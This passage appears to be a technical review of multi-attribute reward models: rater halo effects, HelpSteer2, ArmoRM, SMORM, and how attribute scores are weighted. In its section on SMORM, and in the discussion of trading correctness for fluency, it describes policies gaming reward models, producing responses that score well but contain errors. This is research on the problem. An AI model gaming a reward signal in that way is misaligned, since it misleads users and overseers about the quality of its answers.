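where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two averages. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root estimates what it would be without error. For correctness and helpfulness, this gives $0.943/0.92\approx 1.03$. The same calculation for the other attributes gives:

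| Attribute | Reliability of the three-rater average | Observed correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and with more than 21,000 responses, sampling error is far too small to explain the excess. Independent rating errors therefore cannot produce these figures. Raters may have made the same errors on both attributes, for instance because their general impression of each response affected both scores.

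Another possible explanation for a corrected correlation above 1 is that kappa underestimates the reliability. A single-rater reliability of 0.85 instead of 0.79 would lower the corrected correlation to 1. Wang and colleagues note that annotators rarely rated the same set of responses, which makes reliability harder to estimate. But they also selected the ratings closest to each other, which raises kappa.

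The earlier HelpSteer dataset has the same problem. Its single ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.85. If the errors in two single ratings are independent, their correlation can't be higher than their reliability (or the geometric mean of their reliabilities, if these differ), so HelpSteer's raters would have needed a reliability of at least 0.85. They had less quality control than HelpSteer2's raters, but they may still have reached it, since most of their tasks involved documents that they could check the answer against.

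In its last filtering step, HelpSteer2 dropped samples whose raters disagreed about helpfulness. Agreement about correctness rose almost as much as agreement about helpfulness, from 0.715 to 0.793, while agreement about complexity and verbosity hardly changed. So raters who disagreed about how helpful a response was often disagreed about how correct it was too. This fits with shared errors, but it would also happen if some responses, such as answers to specialist questions, were hard to judge on both attributes.

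Shared errors can also arise without a halo effect. A rater who overlooks a false claim will score both correctness and helpfulness too high, and a lenient rater will score both too high on every response. Shared errors from any source make the attributes seem to explain more of the overall rating than they do.

In the rest of the table, verbosity and complexity are only weakly related to helpfulness, even after correction, so raters were not just giving one overall impression as their rating for all five attributes. Descriptive attributes may be easier to rate separately, because liking a response gives a rater no particular reason to call it long or short. Raters barely distinguished correctness from helpfulness, but the definitions of the two overlap, so the raters may have been following instructions.

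### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to give these ratings. For example, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score responses on HelpSteer2's five attributes and trained smaller models on those scores.

Early results suggested that language models were much worse than people at telling attributes apart. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on four attributes in a single answer. Its scores for coherence and for factual consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so each score can depend on the earlier ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these correlations cover only one pair of attributes.

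In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, then tested twelve newer models for halo. The models scored 2,377 student essays, including 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination that grades writing on five competencies.

Good writers tend to do well on several competencies, so instead of relying on the raw correlations, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from estimates of the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then checked whether a judge who scored an essay above the prediction on one competency also did so on the others. The correlation between these differences from the predictions, called residual halo, averaged 0.264 across the twelve models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

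The comparison with people turned out to depend on the method. Trained human raters had an average residual halo of 0.148, which made the language models look worse. But the human raters had graded different essays, in English, on different traits. Sunkavalli therefore had the language models grade the same English essays on the same traits, and fitted one statistical model to all the scores for each set of essays:

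| | Language models (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The humans now looked worse, even though their scores had not changed. When Sunkavalli analysed the human scores alone, the same raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26. It may have risen because the estimates of essay quality now depended mostly on the language models, which outnumbered the two human raters. A person who liked an essay more than the models did would then score above the prediction on every trait, which looks the same as a halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and adds that the second comparison was not part of the original plan.

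One remedy that did help was scoring each competency in a separate request, which cut the median residual halo of six of the cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

Separate requests do not fully solve the problem, however. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested ten language models as judges, mostly scoring one attribute at a time. They took texts with the same human score on one attribute, such as relevance, and split them in half by how far their human scores on the other attributes were from that score. A judge that scores relevance independently should agree with people equally well in both halves, while one swayed by fluency will agree with them less in the half where relevance and fluency differ more.

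Li and Chaturvedi measure this as the gap in the judge's correlation with human scores between the two halves. For news summaries, GPT-5.4 Mini had an average gap of 0.20, and the gap was statistically significant for all four attributes. For conversations, its average gap was 0.09, and the gap was significant for only one of four attributes. Every model they tested had a significant gap on some attributes, and larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

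Telling judges to ignore the other attributes made almost no difference. Averaged over four tasks, the gap went from 0.183 to 0.186 for one model, from 0.161 to 0.163 for another, and from 0.164 to 0.161 for a third. Having the models delete irrelevant remarks from their written reasoning before choosing a score worked somewhat better, reducing the three gaps to 0.164, 0.142 and 0.139.

Asking narrower questions had mixed results. FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into facts and checks each against the source, had no significant gap. But when Li and Chaturvedi replaced the ratings with lists of yes-or-no questions, all three models they tried had a smaller gap for news summaries and a larger one for conversations.

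Mistakes in the human scores could also produce a gap, since a text with one score out of line with the rest may have been misrated. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed about equally well in both halves, which counts against this explanation. They also take this agreement as a sign that the raters told the attributes apart, but raters subject to the same halo effect would also agree.

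*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an effect in language models similar to the one in the essay experiment with photographs. Researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed a business model, and the famous names shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The paper treats the endorsement as irrelevant, but a rater might reasonably take a successful investor's support, unlike a photograph of an essay's author, as evidence of quality.

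Language models also rate some attributes better than others. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that their scores correlate more closely with human scores on attributes where people agree more with one another. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that the most reliable judge for one attribute can be among the least reliable for another, and proposes a method that estimates each judge's reliability on each attribute without human ratings, then gives more weight to the more reliable judges. The method assumes that a judge's errors on different attributes are independent once the true quality of a text is fixed. A halo violates that assumption, and the method could treat it as a real relationship between the attributes.

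## Training a model to predict the ratings

Once people or language models have rated some responses, developers need a model that predicts ratings for unrated ones. They usually add one small layer to an existing language model and train it to reproduce the collected ratings.

### From text to predicted ratings

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Its last layer normally uses the hidden states to predict the next token. To build a reward model, a developer removes that layer, gives the model the prompt followed by the response, and takes the hidden state of the final token. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the final one can reflect the whole response.

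Call this hidden state $h(x,y)$. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it contains 4,096 numbers. A regression head, which is a linear layer with one output per attribute, turns it into predicted ratings:

$$\hat a_k(x,y)=v_k^\top h(x,y)+b_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

The weights $v_k$ and the constant $b_k$ belong to attribute $k$. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the actual ratings $s_k$:

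$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat a_k(x,y)-s_k\big)^2,$$

averaged over all rated responses. For the copied sentence about blue light, the ratings were 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. If a model predicted 0.5, 1.2, 3.8, 1.0 and 1.5, the loss would be $0.25+0.04+0.04+0+0.25=0.58$.

The formula doesn't define correctness, so the model learns to predict correctness ratings from whatever features of the text go along with them. If raters gave confident responses higher correctness ratings, the model's correctness output will also rise with confidence.

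Squared error also pushes the model toward the average rating when people disagree about a response. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, the prediction with the lowest loss is 2, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the regression head with a network that produces a range of possible ratings for each response. On HelpSteer2 responses with several individual ratings, its predicted helpfulness ratings would have had to shift by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a model that gave a single number.

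### Merging datasets that rate different things

ArmoRM's 19 attributes come from eight datasets with different scales, and no response has all 19 ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, first rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1. A HelpSteer rating of 3 out of 4 became 0.75, and a true-or-false label for safety became 1 or 0. Without rescaling, attributes with longer scales could dominate training, because an error of half the scale adds 4 to the loss on a scale from 0 to 4, but 20.25 on a scale from 1 to 10.

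Rescaling puts the ratings on the same numerical range, but a response rated 0.75 by a HelpSteer contractor may still be of quite different quality from one rated 0.75 by GPT-4.

To handle the missing ratings, the team left them out of the loss. With $m_k=1$ if a response has a rating for attribute $k$ and $m_k=0$ if it does not, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k\big(\hat a_k(x,y)-s_k\big)^2.$$

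A HelpSteer response therefore trains only the five HelpSteer outputs. The finished model still predicts all 19 attributes for every response, so even a poem gets a score for code readability. Some of these predictions are for kinds of text that the attribute's raters never saw. The data also contain little direct evidence about how attributes from different datasets correlate, since few if any responses have, for example, both a human rating of verbosity and a GPT-4 rating of honesty.

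### Training the whole model or only the new layer

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the whole language model together with the regression head. They went through the data twice and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out ratings. ArmoRM's developers froze the language model and trained only the regression head, which has about 78,000 weights ($19\times4{,}096$). They computed and stored the hidden states once, then fitted the head on a CPU with standard linear regression.

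Freezing takes much less compute, but the regression head can then use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the existing hidden state. ArmoRM started from a model already trained on pairwise preferences, so that model's hidden states presumably contained a good deal of information about quality.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* trained five attribute heads on frozen hidden states, with and without first adapting the language model to 95,017 preference pairs. Adaptation raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 64.7% to 66.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 66.0% to 68.1% for one with 8 billion. The hidden states therefore contained most of what the heads needed before any preference training.

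Whether the model is frozen also determines whether the ratings for one attribute can affect the predictions for another. With a frozen model, each output has its own weights, so the regressions are separate. If the whole model is trained, the correctness ratings can change the hidden states that the verbosity output uses, which may make its predictions better or worse.

### HelpSteer2's results and newer benchmarks

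Wang and colleagues tested the HelpSteer2 models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A model passes a task if it gives the better response a higher score. A reward model built on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 was trained on only about 10,000 pairs of responses. It scored 92.0% and led the public ranking in June 2024.

The team also trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets:

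| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

The two HelpSteer datasets use the same five attributes and the same scale, so the gap of almost 23 points must come from the data. HelpSteer2 used more raters per response, stronger and more varied models to write the responses, and prompts from real conversations instead of business documents. The comparison can't separate these causes. The model trained on HelpSteer did well on ordinary chat but only slightly better than guessing on safety and reasoning.

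Wang and colleagues credit much of HelpSteer2's success to predicting ratings instead of choices. They argue that because longer responses tend to be more helpful, a model trained only on choices may learn to reward length instead of quality, while a model that must also predict verbosity can learn to separate the two. This is plausible, but the experiments in the table compare datasets, not training methods, so they do not test it.

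Newer benchmarks are harder, and multi-attribute models no longer lead on them. In most categories of RewardBench 2, a model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. According to figures Wang and colleagues collected for their diffusion model, ArmoRM scores 66.5% on it, compared with about 90% on the original RewardBench. A 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and then on choices between responses, scores 76.7%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which learned from pairwise preferences and has a single output, scores 78.2%.

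On JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell correct from incorrect answers to difficult questions, the same three models score 53.2%, 65.8% and 73.4%, where guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM has outputs for truthfulness and correctness, but these evidently do not let it recognise a correct answer when the question is hard. The three models also differ in age, size and training data, so comparing their scores doesn't establish whether ratings or choices make better training data.

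### Ratings and choices compared on the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference contains both ratings and choices for the same prompts and responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two more fairly by training models on each. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Earlier researchers often had to derive choices from ratings, an approach that gave poor results in the team's early experiments.

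The raters had also marked the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better, which the team coded as $m=1$, 2 or 3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores this information. The team tried two ways of using it, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

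Suppose raters called one response much better than another, and the model scores it one point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes the model to make the gap large. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data.

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
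| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on choices differ in accuracy by 0.3 points. With 2,985 tasks, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the two methods are practically tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it, including how strongly people prefer one response over another.

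Training on helpfulness ratings first and choices afterwards gave the best result. The two plausibly complement each other, since raters often preferred one of two responses with equal helpfulness scores. The gain was small, at 0.7 points, and only the scaled loss produced it. Training from the same helpfulness model reached 92.7% with the ordinary loss and 93.0% with the margin loss, no better than that model had scored already. The team raised the best score to 94.1% with ExPO, which moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed between the two stages of training. This was the highest score on RewardBench at the start of October 2024.

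### What the other four attributes add

The model that predicted all five attributes scored 0.6 points lower than the one that predicted only helpfulness. It did slightly better on Chat-Hard, where both responses are fairly good (85.5% against 84.2%), and slightly worse in the other three categories. Learning to predict correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore did not visibly help the model choose between responses.

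People may still value correctness despite this result, because helpfulness was the raters' overall judgement and already reflected whatever they valued, including correctness. The result does weaken the argument that a model must predict verbosity to avoid mistaking length for quality, since a model trained without verbosity ratings did at least as well. However, RewardBench was a weak test of that argument because it does not systematically vary length while holding quality fixed.

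With a frozen language model, there is a mathematical reason to expect no benefit. Put the hidden states of all rated responses in a matrix $H$ and the ratings for attribute $k$ in a vector $s_k$. Linear regression gives the weights $v_k=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top s_k$. If a developer then combines the attributes with fixed weights $w_k$, the result is

$$\sum_k w_k v_k=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top\Big(\sum_k w_k s_k\Big).$$

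The right-hand side is the prediction of a single regression on the combined rating. So if every response has all five ratings, five outputs combined with fixed weights rank responses exactly as one output would. Extra attributes can improve the ranking only if they change the hidden states during training, or if the weights vary with the prompt.

Multi-Head ProbeRM reports nearly this comparison. With the 4-billion-parameter model, averaging the outputs of five heads gave 66.02%, and training one head on the average rating gave 65.85%. With the larger model, the figures were 68.06% and 66.98%. The two methods are not quite equivalent here because the training used a curved function to keep each output between 1 and 5, used a modified squared error, and stopped separately for each head. These details, or chance, must account for the differences.

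The main argument for extra attributes is therefore that they help explain the model's scores. On HelpSteer2's data, they lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which many developers would accept for a useful explanation of why a response scored well. But the accuracy figures don't measure whether that explanation is correct.

### What absolute ratings preserve

Training on ratings has another advantage that RewardBench does not measure. The scores stay close to the scale the raters used, so a predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. Scores from the Bradley-Terry loss have no fixed scale, and NVIDIA's best model gave the RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data, where a developer may want to keep every response above some threshold. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for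 reinforcement learning.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this advantage directly. For a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the predicted rating minus the actual rating of response $j$, and $\bar e$ the average of these errors. The squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}.$$

The first part of the loss measures errors in comparing responses to the same prompt, and the second measures the error in the model's average score for that prompt. The experiment compared small models trained on HelpSteer with the full loss to models trained on the first part alone. Each model then picked the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 prompts.

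Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those trained without the second part were slightly better at comparing responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But the responses they picked from the pool averaged 0.12 points lower in helpfulness, on the scale from 0 to 4. A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would have given higher scores to the models that were worse at filtering.

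### Training on ratings and choices together

Choices are easier to collect in large numbers than careful ratings of several attributes, so a model trained only on ratings may be weak. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they averaged the scores of two separate models for best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ candidate responses.

To avoid this, they developed SMORM, which trains both kinds of output on one language model. A preference head with weights $v_S$ learns from choices, and the attribute heads learn from ratings:

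$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(v_S^\top\big[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big]\Big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v_k^\top h(x',y')-s_k\big)^2.$$

The choices and ratings can come from different prompts, which is why the second term has $x'$ and $y'$. Both terms adjust the same hidden states, so training on one kind of data can affect the model's predictions of the other. After training, a developer can use the preference score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of those two numbers.

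To measure reward hacking, the researchers used one reward model to choose responses or train a policy, and a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained SMORM on about 80,000 preference pairs and the matching part of HelpSteer2, then used prompts from another dataset. They increased $n$ from 1 to 405 in the best-of-n test. For the reinforcement learning test they used PPO, an algorithm that raises a policy's reward while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point.

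With a 2-billion-parameter language model, two earlier defences each failed one of the tests. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved the gold score under PPO, but the score fell as best-of-n selection intensified. ODIN, which has separate outputs for quality and length, showed the opposite pattern. SMORM's gold score rose in both tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary reward model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking on the new prompts, but SMORM still scored higher.

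SMORM's preference head worked about as well by itself as it did averaged with the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Under certain conditions, the average attribute score is at least a multiple of the preference score $r$, minus a constant:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat a_k(x,y)\;\ge\;c\,r(x,y)-\varepsilon.$$

If this is right, a response can't get a very high preference score while scoring badly on the attributes as a whole, so the preference head partly measures what the attribute heads measure.

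The most important condition is one that Zhang and colleagues call positive correlation. Let $\alpha_k$ be the average amount by which attribute head $k$ scores chosen responses above rejected ones. The theorem requires $\sum_k\alpha_k\ge 0$, and $c$ is proportional to this sum. This amounts to assuming that the attributes, taken together, agree with people's choices on average. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because annotators usually give better attribute scores to the responses people choose. But because the theorem assumes that attributes and preferences agree, it can't be evidence that they do.

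The theorem also guarantees little. It assumes that the hidden states are bounded, so all the scores are bounded too, and some sufficiently large $\varepsilon$ satisfies the inequality whatever the model has learned. The result is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and the theorem does not establish how small it is.

Even then, it sets a minimum for each response's average attribute score but doesn't determine which response has the higher average. With $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, preference scores of 4 and 2 guarantee average attribute scores of at least 1 and 0. The actual averages could be 1.2 and 3, so the response with the higher preference score would have the lower average. And since only the average has a minimum, a response could still score very low for correctness if it scored well on the other attributes.

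Joint training helped the attribute heads predict preferences. With the 7-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2's ratings, adding 40,000 preference pairs raised the accuracy of the average attribute score from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of responses, the accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.4%.

The preference data may have caused this improvement by producing hidden states from which the heads can measure each attribute better, or by pulling all the attribute scores towards a general impression of quality. Either effect would raise the benchmark scores, but the second would make the separate scores less useful as explanations. Checking each head against new human ratings of its attribute would help to distinguish the two effects.

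### Do reward models represent the attributes separately?

Researchers can also check whether a reward model's hidden states contain information about attribute ratings that the model was not trained to predict. They keep the model fixed and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a rating from the hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that rating.

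In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict ratings for harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes. In the easier version of their test, with two levels per attribute, the best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6%. No model ranked near the top on every attribute.

Some of the high accuracies may mean little. Five reward models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters and different designs, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. The probes would all get the same score if they gave every response the more common label.

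The researchers also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each to train a policy. For each attribute, the probe's accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the policy beat its starting point on that attribute. But more training data may improve a reward model in every respect, so these correlations do not show that the reward model's representation of a particular attribute made the policy better.

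A probe can succeed even when the attributes are not separate. Correctness and helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.85 in HelpSteer, so a probe could predict correctness fairly well from general quality alone. Multi-Head ProbeRM's developers tried to rule this out for their five heads, which learned from ratings by two language models. For each attribute, they removed whatever the other four attributes could account for from both the predictions and the ratings. The remainders still correlated at 0.59 to 0.79, so each head had learned something specific to its attribute, at least as the two language models rated it.

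Information in a hidden state may also have no effect on the reward. For example, a probe could find a response's verbosity in a reward model whose final layer doesn't use it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined a related problem in ArmoRM and an earlier Skywork model. A reward model's final hidden state is a sum of contributions from its internal components, so it is possible to calculate how much each one adds to the score. *reward-lens* compared these amounts with the effect of swapping a component's activity for a preferred response with its activity for the rejected one.

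The two rankings would agree if the amounts identified the important components, but their average rank correlation was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Numbers read from a reward model's internal state are therefore a poor guide to what would change its score, possibly because other components compensate when one changes.

Changing the response itself is a more direct test. Multi-Head ProbeRM's developers had a language model damage 200 good responses in one respect at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and had people check and correct the edits. On average, each kind of damage lowered the score for the damaged attribute the most. But the scores were far from independent. On a scale from 1 to 5, damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 points and the score for complying with the prompt's requirements by 0.86. Some of that overlap may be legitimate, since a badly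 organised response can also break instructions about format. Making responses less accurate lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 points.

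## Combining attribute scores into one preference

A trained regression head gives a response five scores, or 19 in ArmoRM's case. To rank responses or train a policy, a developer has to combine these into one number, usually a weighted sum. The weights may also show how much people care about each attribute, such as correctness, but how reliably they do so depends on where they came from.

### Fixed weights

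For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA combined three of the five outputs of their 70-billion-parameter reward model into a "goodness score":

$$G=0.65\,(\text{helpfulness})+0.8\,(\text{correctness})+0.45\,(\text{coherence}).$$

They chose the weights that best separated the better responses from the worse ones in RewardBench. They then used the score to train policies. In one experiment, a policy wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a training pair. In another, the score was the reward for PPO.

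Suppose the reward model predicts these ratings for two responses:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Score | Score with a coherence weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.235 | 6.430 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.245 | 6.420 |

B wins by 0.01, because its lead in correctness is worth 0.32 and A's leads in helpfulness and coherence are worth 0.13 and 0.18, or 0.31 together. Raising the coherence weight from 0.45 to 0.5 adds 0.02 to A's side, so A wins instead. It would be hard to justify choosing 0.45 over 0.5 from what is known about readers.

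Most pairs are not this close, so accuracy on a benchmark barely depends on the exact weights. For their 340-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights on all five attributes in steps of 0.01 and found 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Searching in steps of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, using whole numbers lowered it by 0.2, and using helpfulness alone lowered it by 1.0. The model's documentation, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, recommends the searched weights to anyone who wants a single score.

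The team searched for these weights on the same benchmark it used to report the model's accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that this risks data leakage, since the weights may suit those test pairs. The effect on the reported accuracy was probably small, because helpfulness alone, which needs no search, would still have scored about 91.0%, slightly more than ArmoRM. Leakage is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the weights as a description of human priorities, because the weights partly reflect how the benchmark's makers picked good and bad responses.

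The size of a weight can also be misleading. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a weight affects a comparison only through its product with the difference in scores, $w_k\Delta_k$. In HelpSteer2, human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence. A difference of one standard deviation therefore changes the goodness score by 1.02 for correctness and by 0.29 for coherence, less than a third as much, although coherence has more than half the weight of correctness.

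The same paper compared three sets of weights for lists of criteria: equal weights, importance weights supplied by a benchmark, and weights that a small network learned from labelled examples. Replacing equal weights with the importance weights lowered an accuracy measure called Exact in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. The learned weights raised it in nine settings and lowered it by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth, but they need labelled data and can overfit. So a developer who knows how important each criterion is may still get the wrong ranking by using those importances as weights.

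### Trading correctness for fluency

A weighted sum fixes how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another. In the goodness score, one extra point of coherence makes up for losing 0.56 points of correctness. If two responses are equally helpful, one with a correctness of 3 and a coherence of 2 gets 3.3 points from these two attributes, while one with a correctness of 2 and a coherence of 4 gets 3.4. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, a correctness of 3 means the response has no misleading or invented information, while a 2 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. The score therefore ranks the response with false statements higher because it is more coherent.

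This would rarely happen in HelpSteer2's data. Few responses have a coherence as low as 2, and raters who lowered a response's correctness nearly always lowered its helpfulness too. If both fall by a point, the response's score drops by 1.45, and coherence would have to rise by more than three points to compensate. The danger is greater when a policy is trained against the score, because training can push the policy toward responses that sound good but contain errors the reward model misses.

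Equal weights have the same weakness, and it gets worse as the number of criteria grows. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes one case where minor stylistic criteria together outweigh factual correctness, and another where overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation repeatedly. In the five-score average of *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, half-point gains on each of the other four scores offset a two-point loss in accuracy.

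A developer could prevent such trades by using the multiplicative form from decision analysis, or by rejecting any response whose correctness falls below a minimum. It is unclear whether either would predict preferences better. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared several ways of combining scores from language-model judges, each of which rated a different quality. A weighted sum explained 54.4% of the variance in preference ratings. An additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve, explained 57.5%. A neural network, which can also let the value of one quality depend on another, explained 57.8%, so the interactions added almost nothing. But if few responses in the data were both fluent and false, a model could fit well without accounting for that combination.

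Giving correctness the largest weight did not make NVIDIA's policy more truthful either. After PPO with the goodness score, the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of choosing between true and false answers, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the policy got worse at answering them. If so, the weights did not cause the drop, but the result still shows that giving *predicted* correctness a high weight does not guarantee correct answers.

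### Requesting attribute levels instead of weighting them

SteerLM gives the attribute ratings to a language model as input instead of combining them in a weighted sum. A reward model first labels every response in a training set with predicted ratings. Developers then fine-tune the language model to write each response when given the prompt and those ratings. The language model learns what a response with a verbosity of 1 or 4 looks like, so developers can then ask for the levels they want.

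For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues requested scores of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They had requested 4 for every attribute with the original HelpSteer, but HelpSteer2's responses were about three times as long, and moderate complexity and verbosity now gave better results. Requesting a score can express a preference for the middle of the scale, which a single weight on an attribute cannot.

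The original method never checks whether the language model's responses have the requested levels. SteerLM 2.0 adds such a check, based on Bayes' rule. For requested ratings $a$, it trains the language model towards the distribution

$$P(y\mid a,x)\propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x).$$

$P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write response $y$, and $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the probability, according to the reward model, that this response has the requested ratings. The language model writes ten responses to each prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce those for which both probabilities are high. When no response has all the requested ratings, the attributes still have to be traded off against each other. The reward model's probabilities then determine which miss is penalized least, and these are harder to inspect than a list of weights.

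After two rounds of SteerLM 2.0, the average MT Bench score was 8.28 out of 10, compared with 7.96 before any of this training, 8.17 for the original SteerLM and 8.13 for PPO with the goodness score. But the team also used MT Bench to decide which version of a model to keep, and results on other tests got worse. The TruthfulQA score fell slightly, from 0.603 to 0.591, and a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 32.9% to 29.9%.

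### ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid for ArmoRM, since an attribute such as safety matters more for some prompts than for others. They added a gating network that computes the attribute weights from the prompt.

The gating network takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which the language model has to compute anyway. It has three hidden layers and outputs one number $z_k$ per attribute. A softmax function converts these into weights:

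$$g_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19}e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every response to that prompt and for every reader.

Positive weights caused a problem with length. Most of the 19 attribute scores rose with verbosity, so any positive combination of them would reward longer responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected each predicted score $\hat a_k$ by subtracting a multiple of the predicted HelpSteer verbosity rating $\hat a_{\text{verb}}$:

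$$a'_k=\hat a_k-\lambda_k\,\hat a_{\text{verb}}.$$

They set $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the values. The final score is $R=\sum_k g_k(x)\,a'_k(x,y)$.

The correction makes each attribute uncorrelated with verbosity on average in one dataset, UltraFeedback. A correlation may remain on other data or for a particular kind of prompt. The final score may also correlate with verbosity even on UltraFeedback, because the weights change from prompt to prompt and because a sum of scores can have a rank correlation with verbosity when none of the individual scores does. If longer responses in UltraFeedback were more complete, the correction also removes part of that legitimate advantage.

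To train the gating network, the team froze everything else and used the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra parameter, $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\beta R_c}}{e^{\beta R_c}+e^{\beta R_r}}.$$

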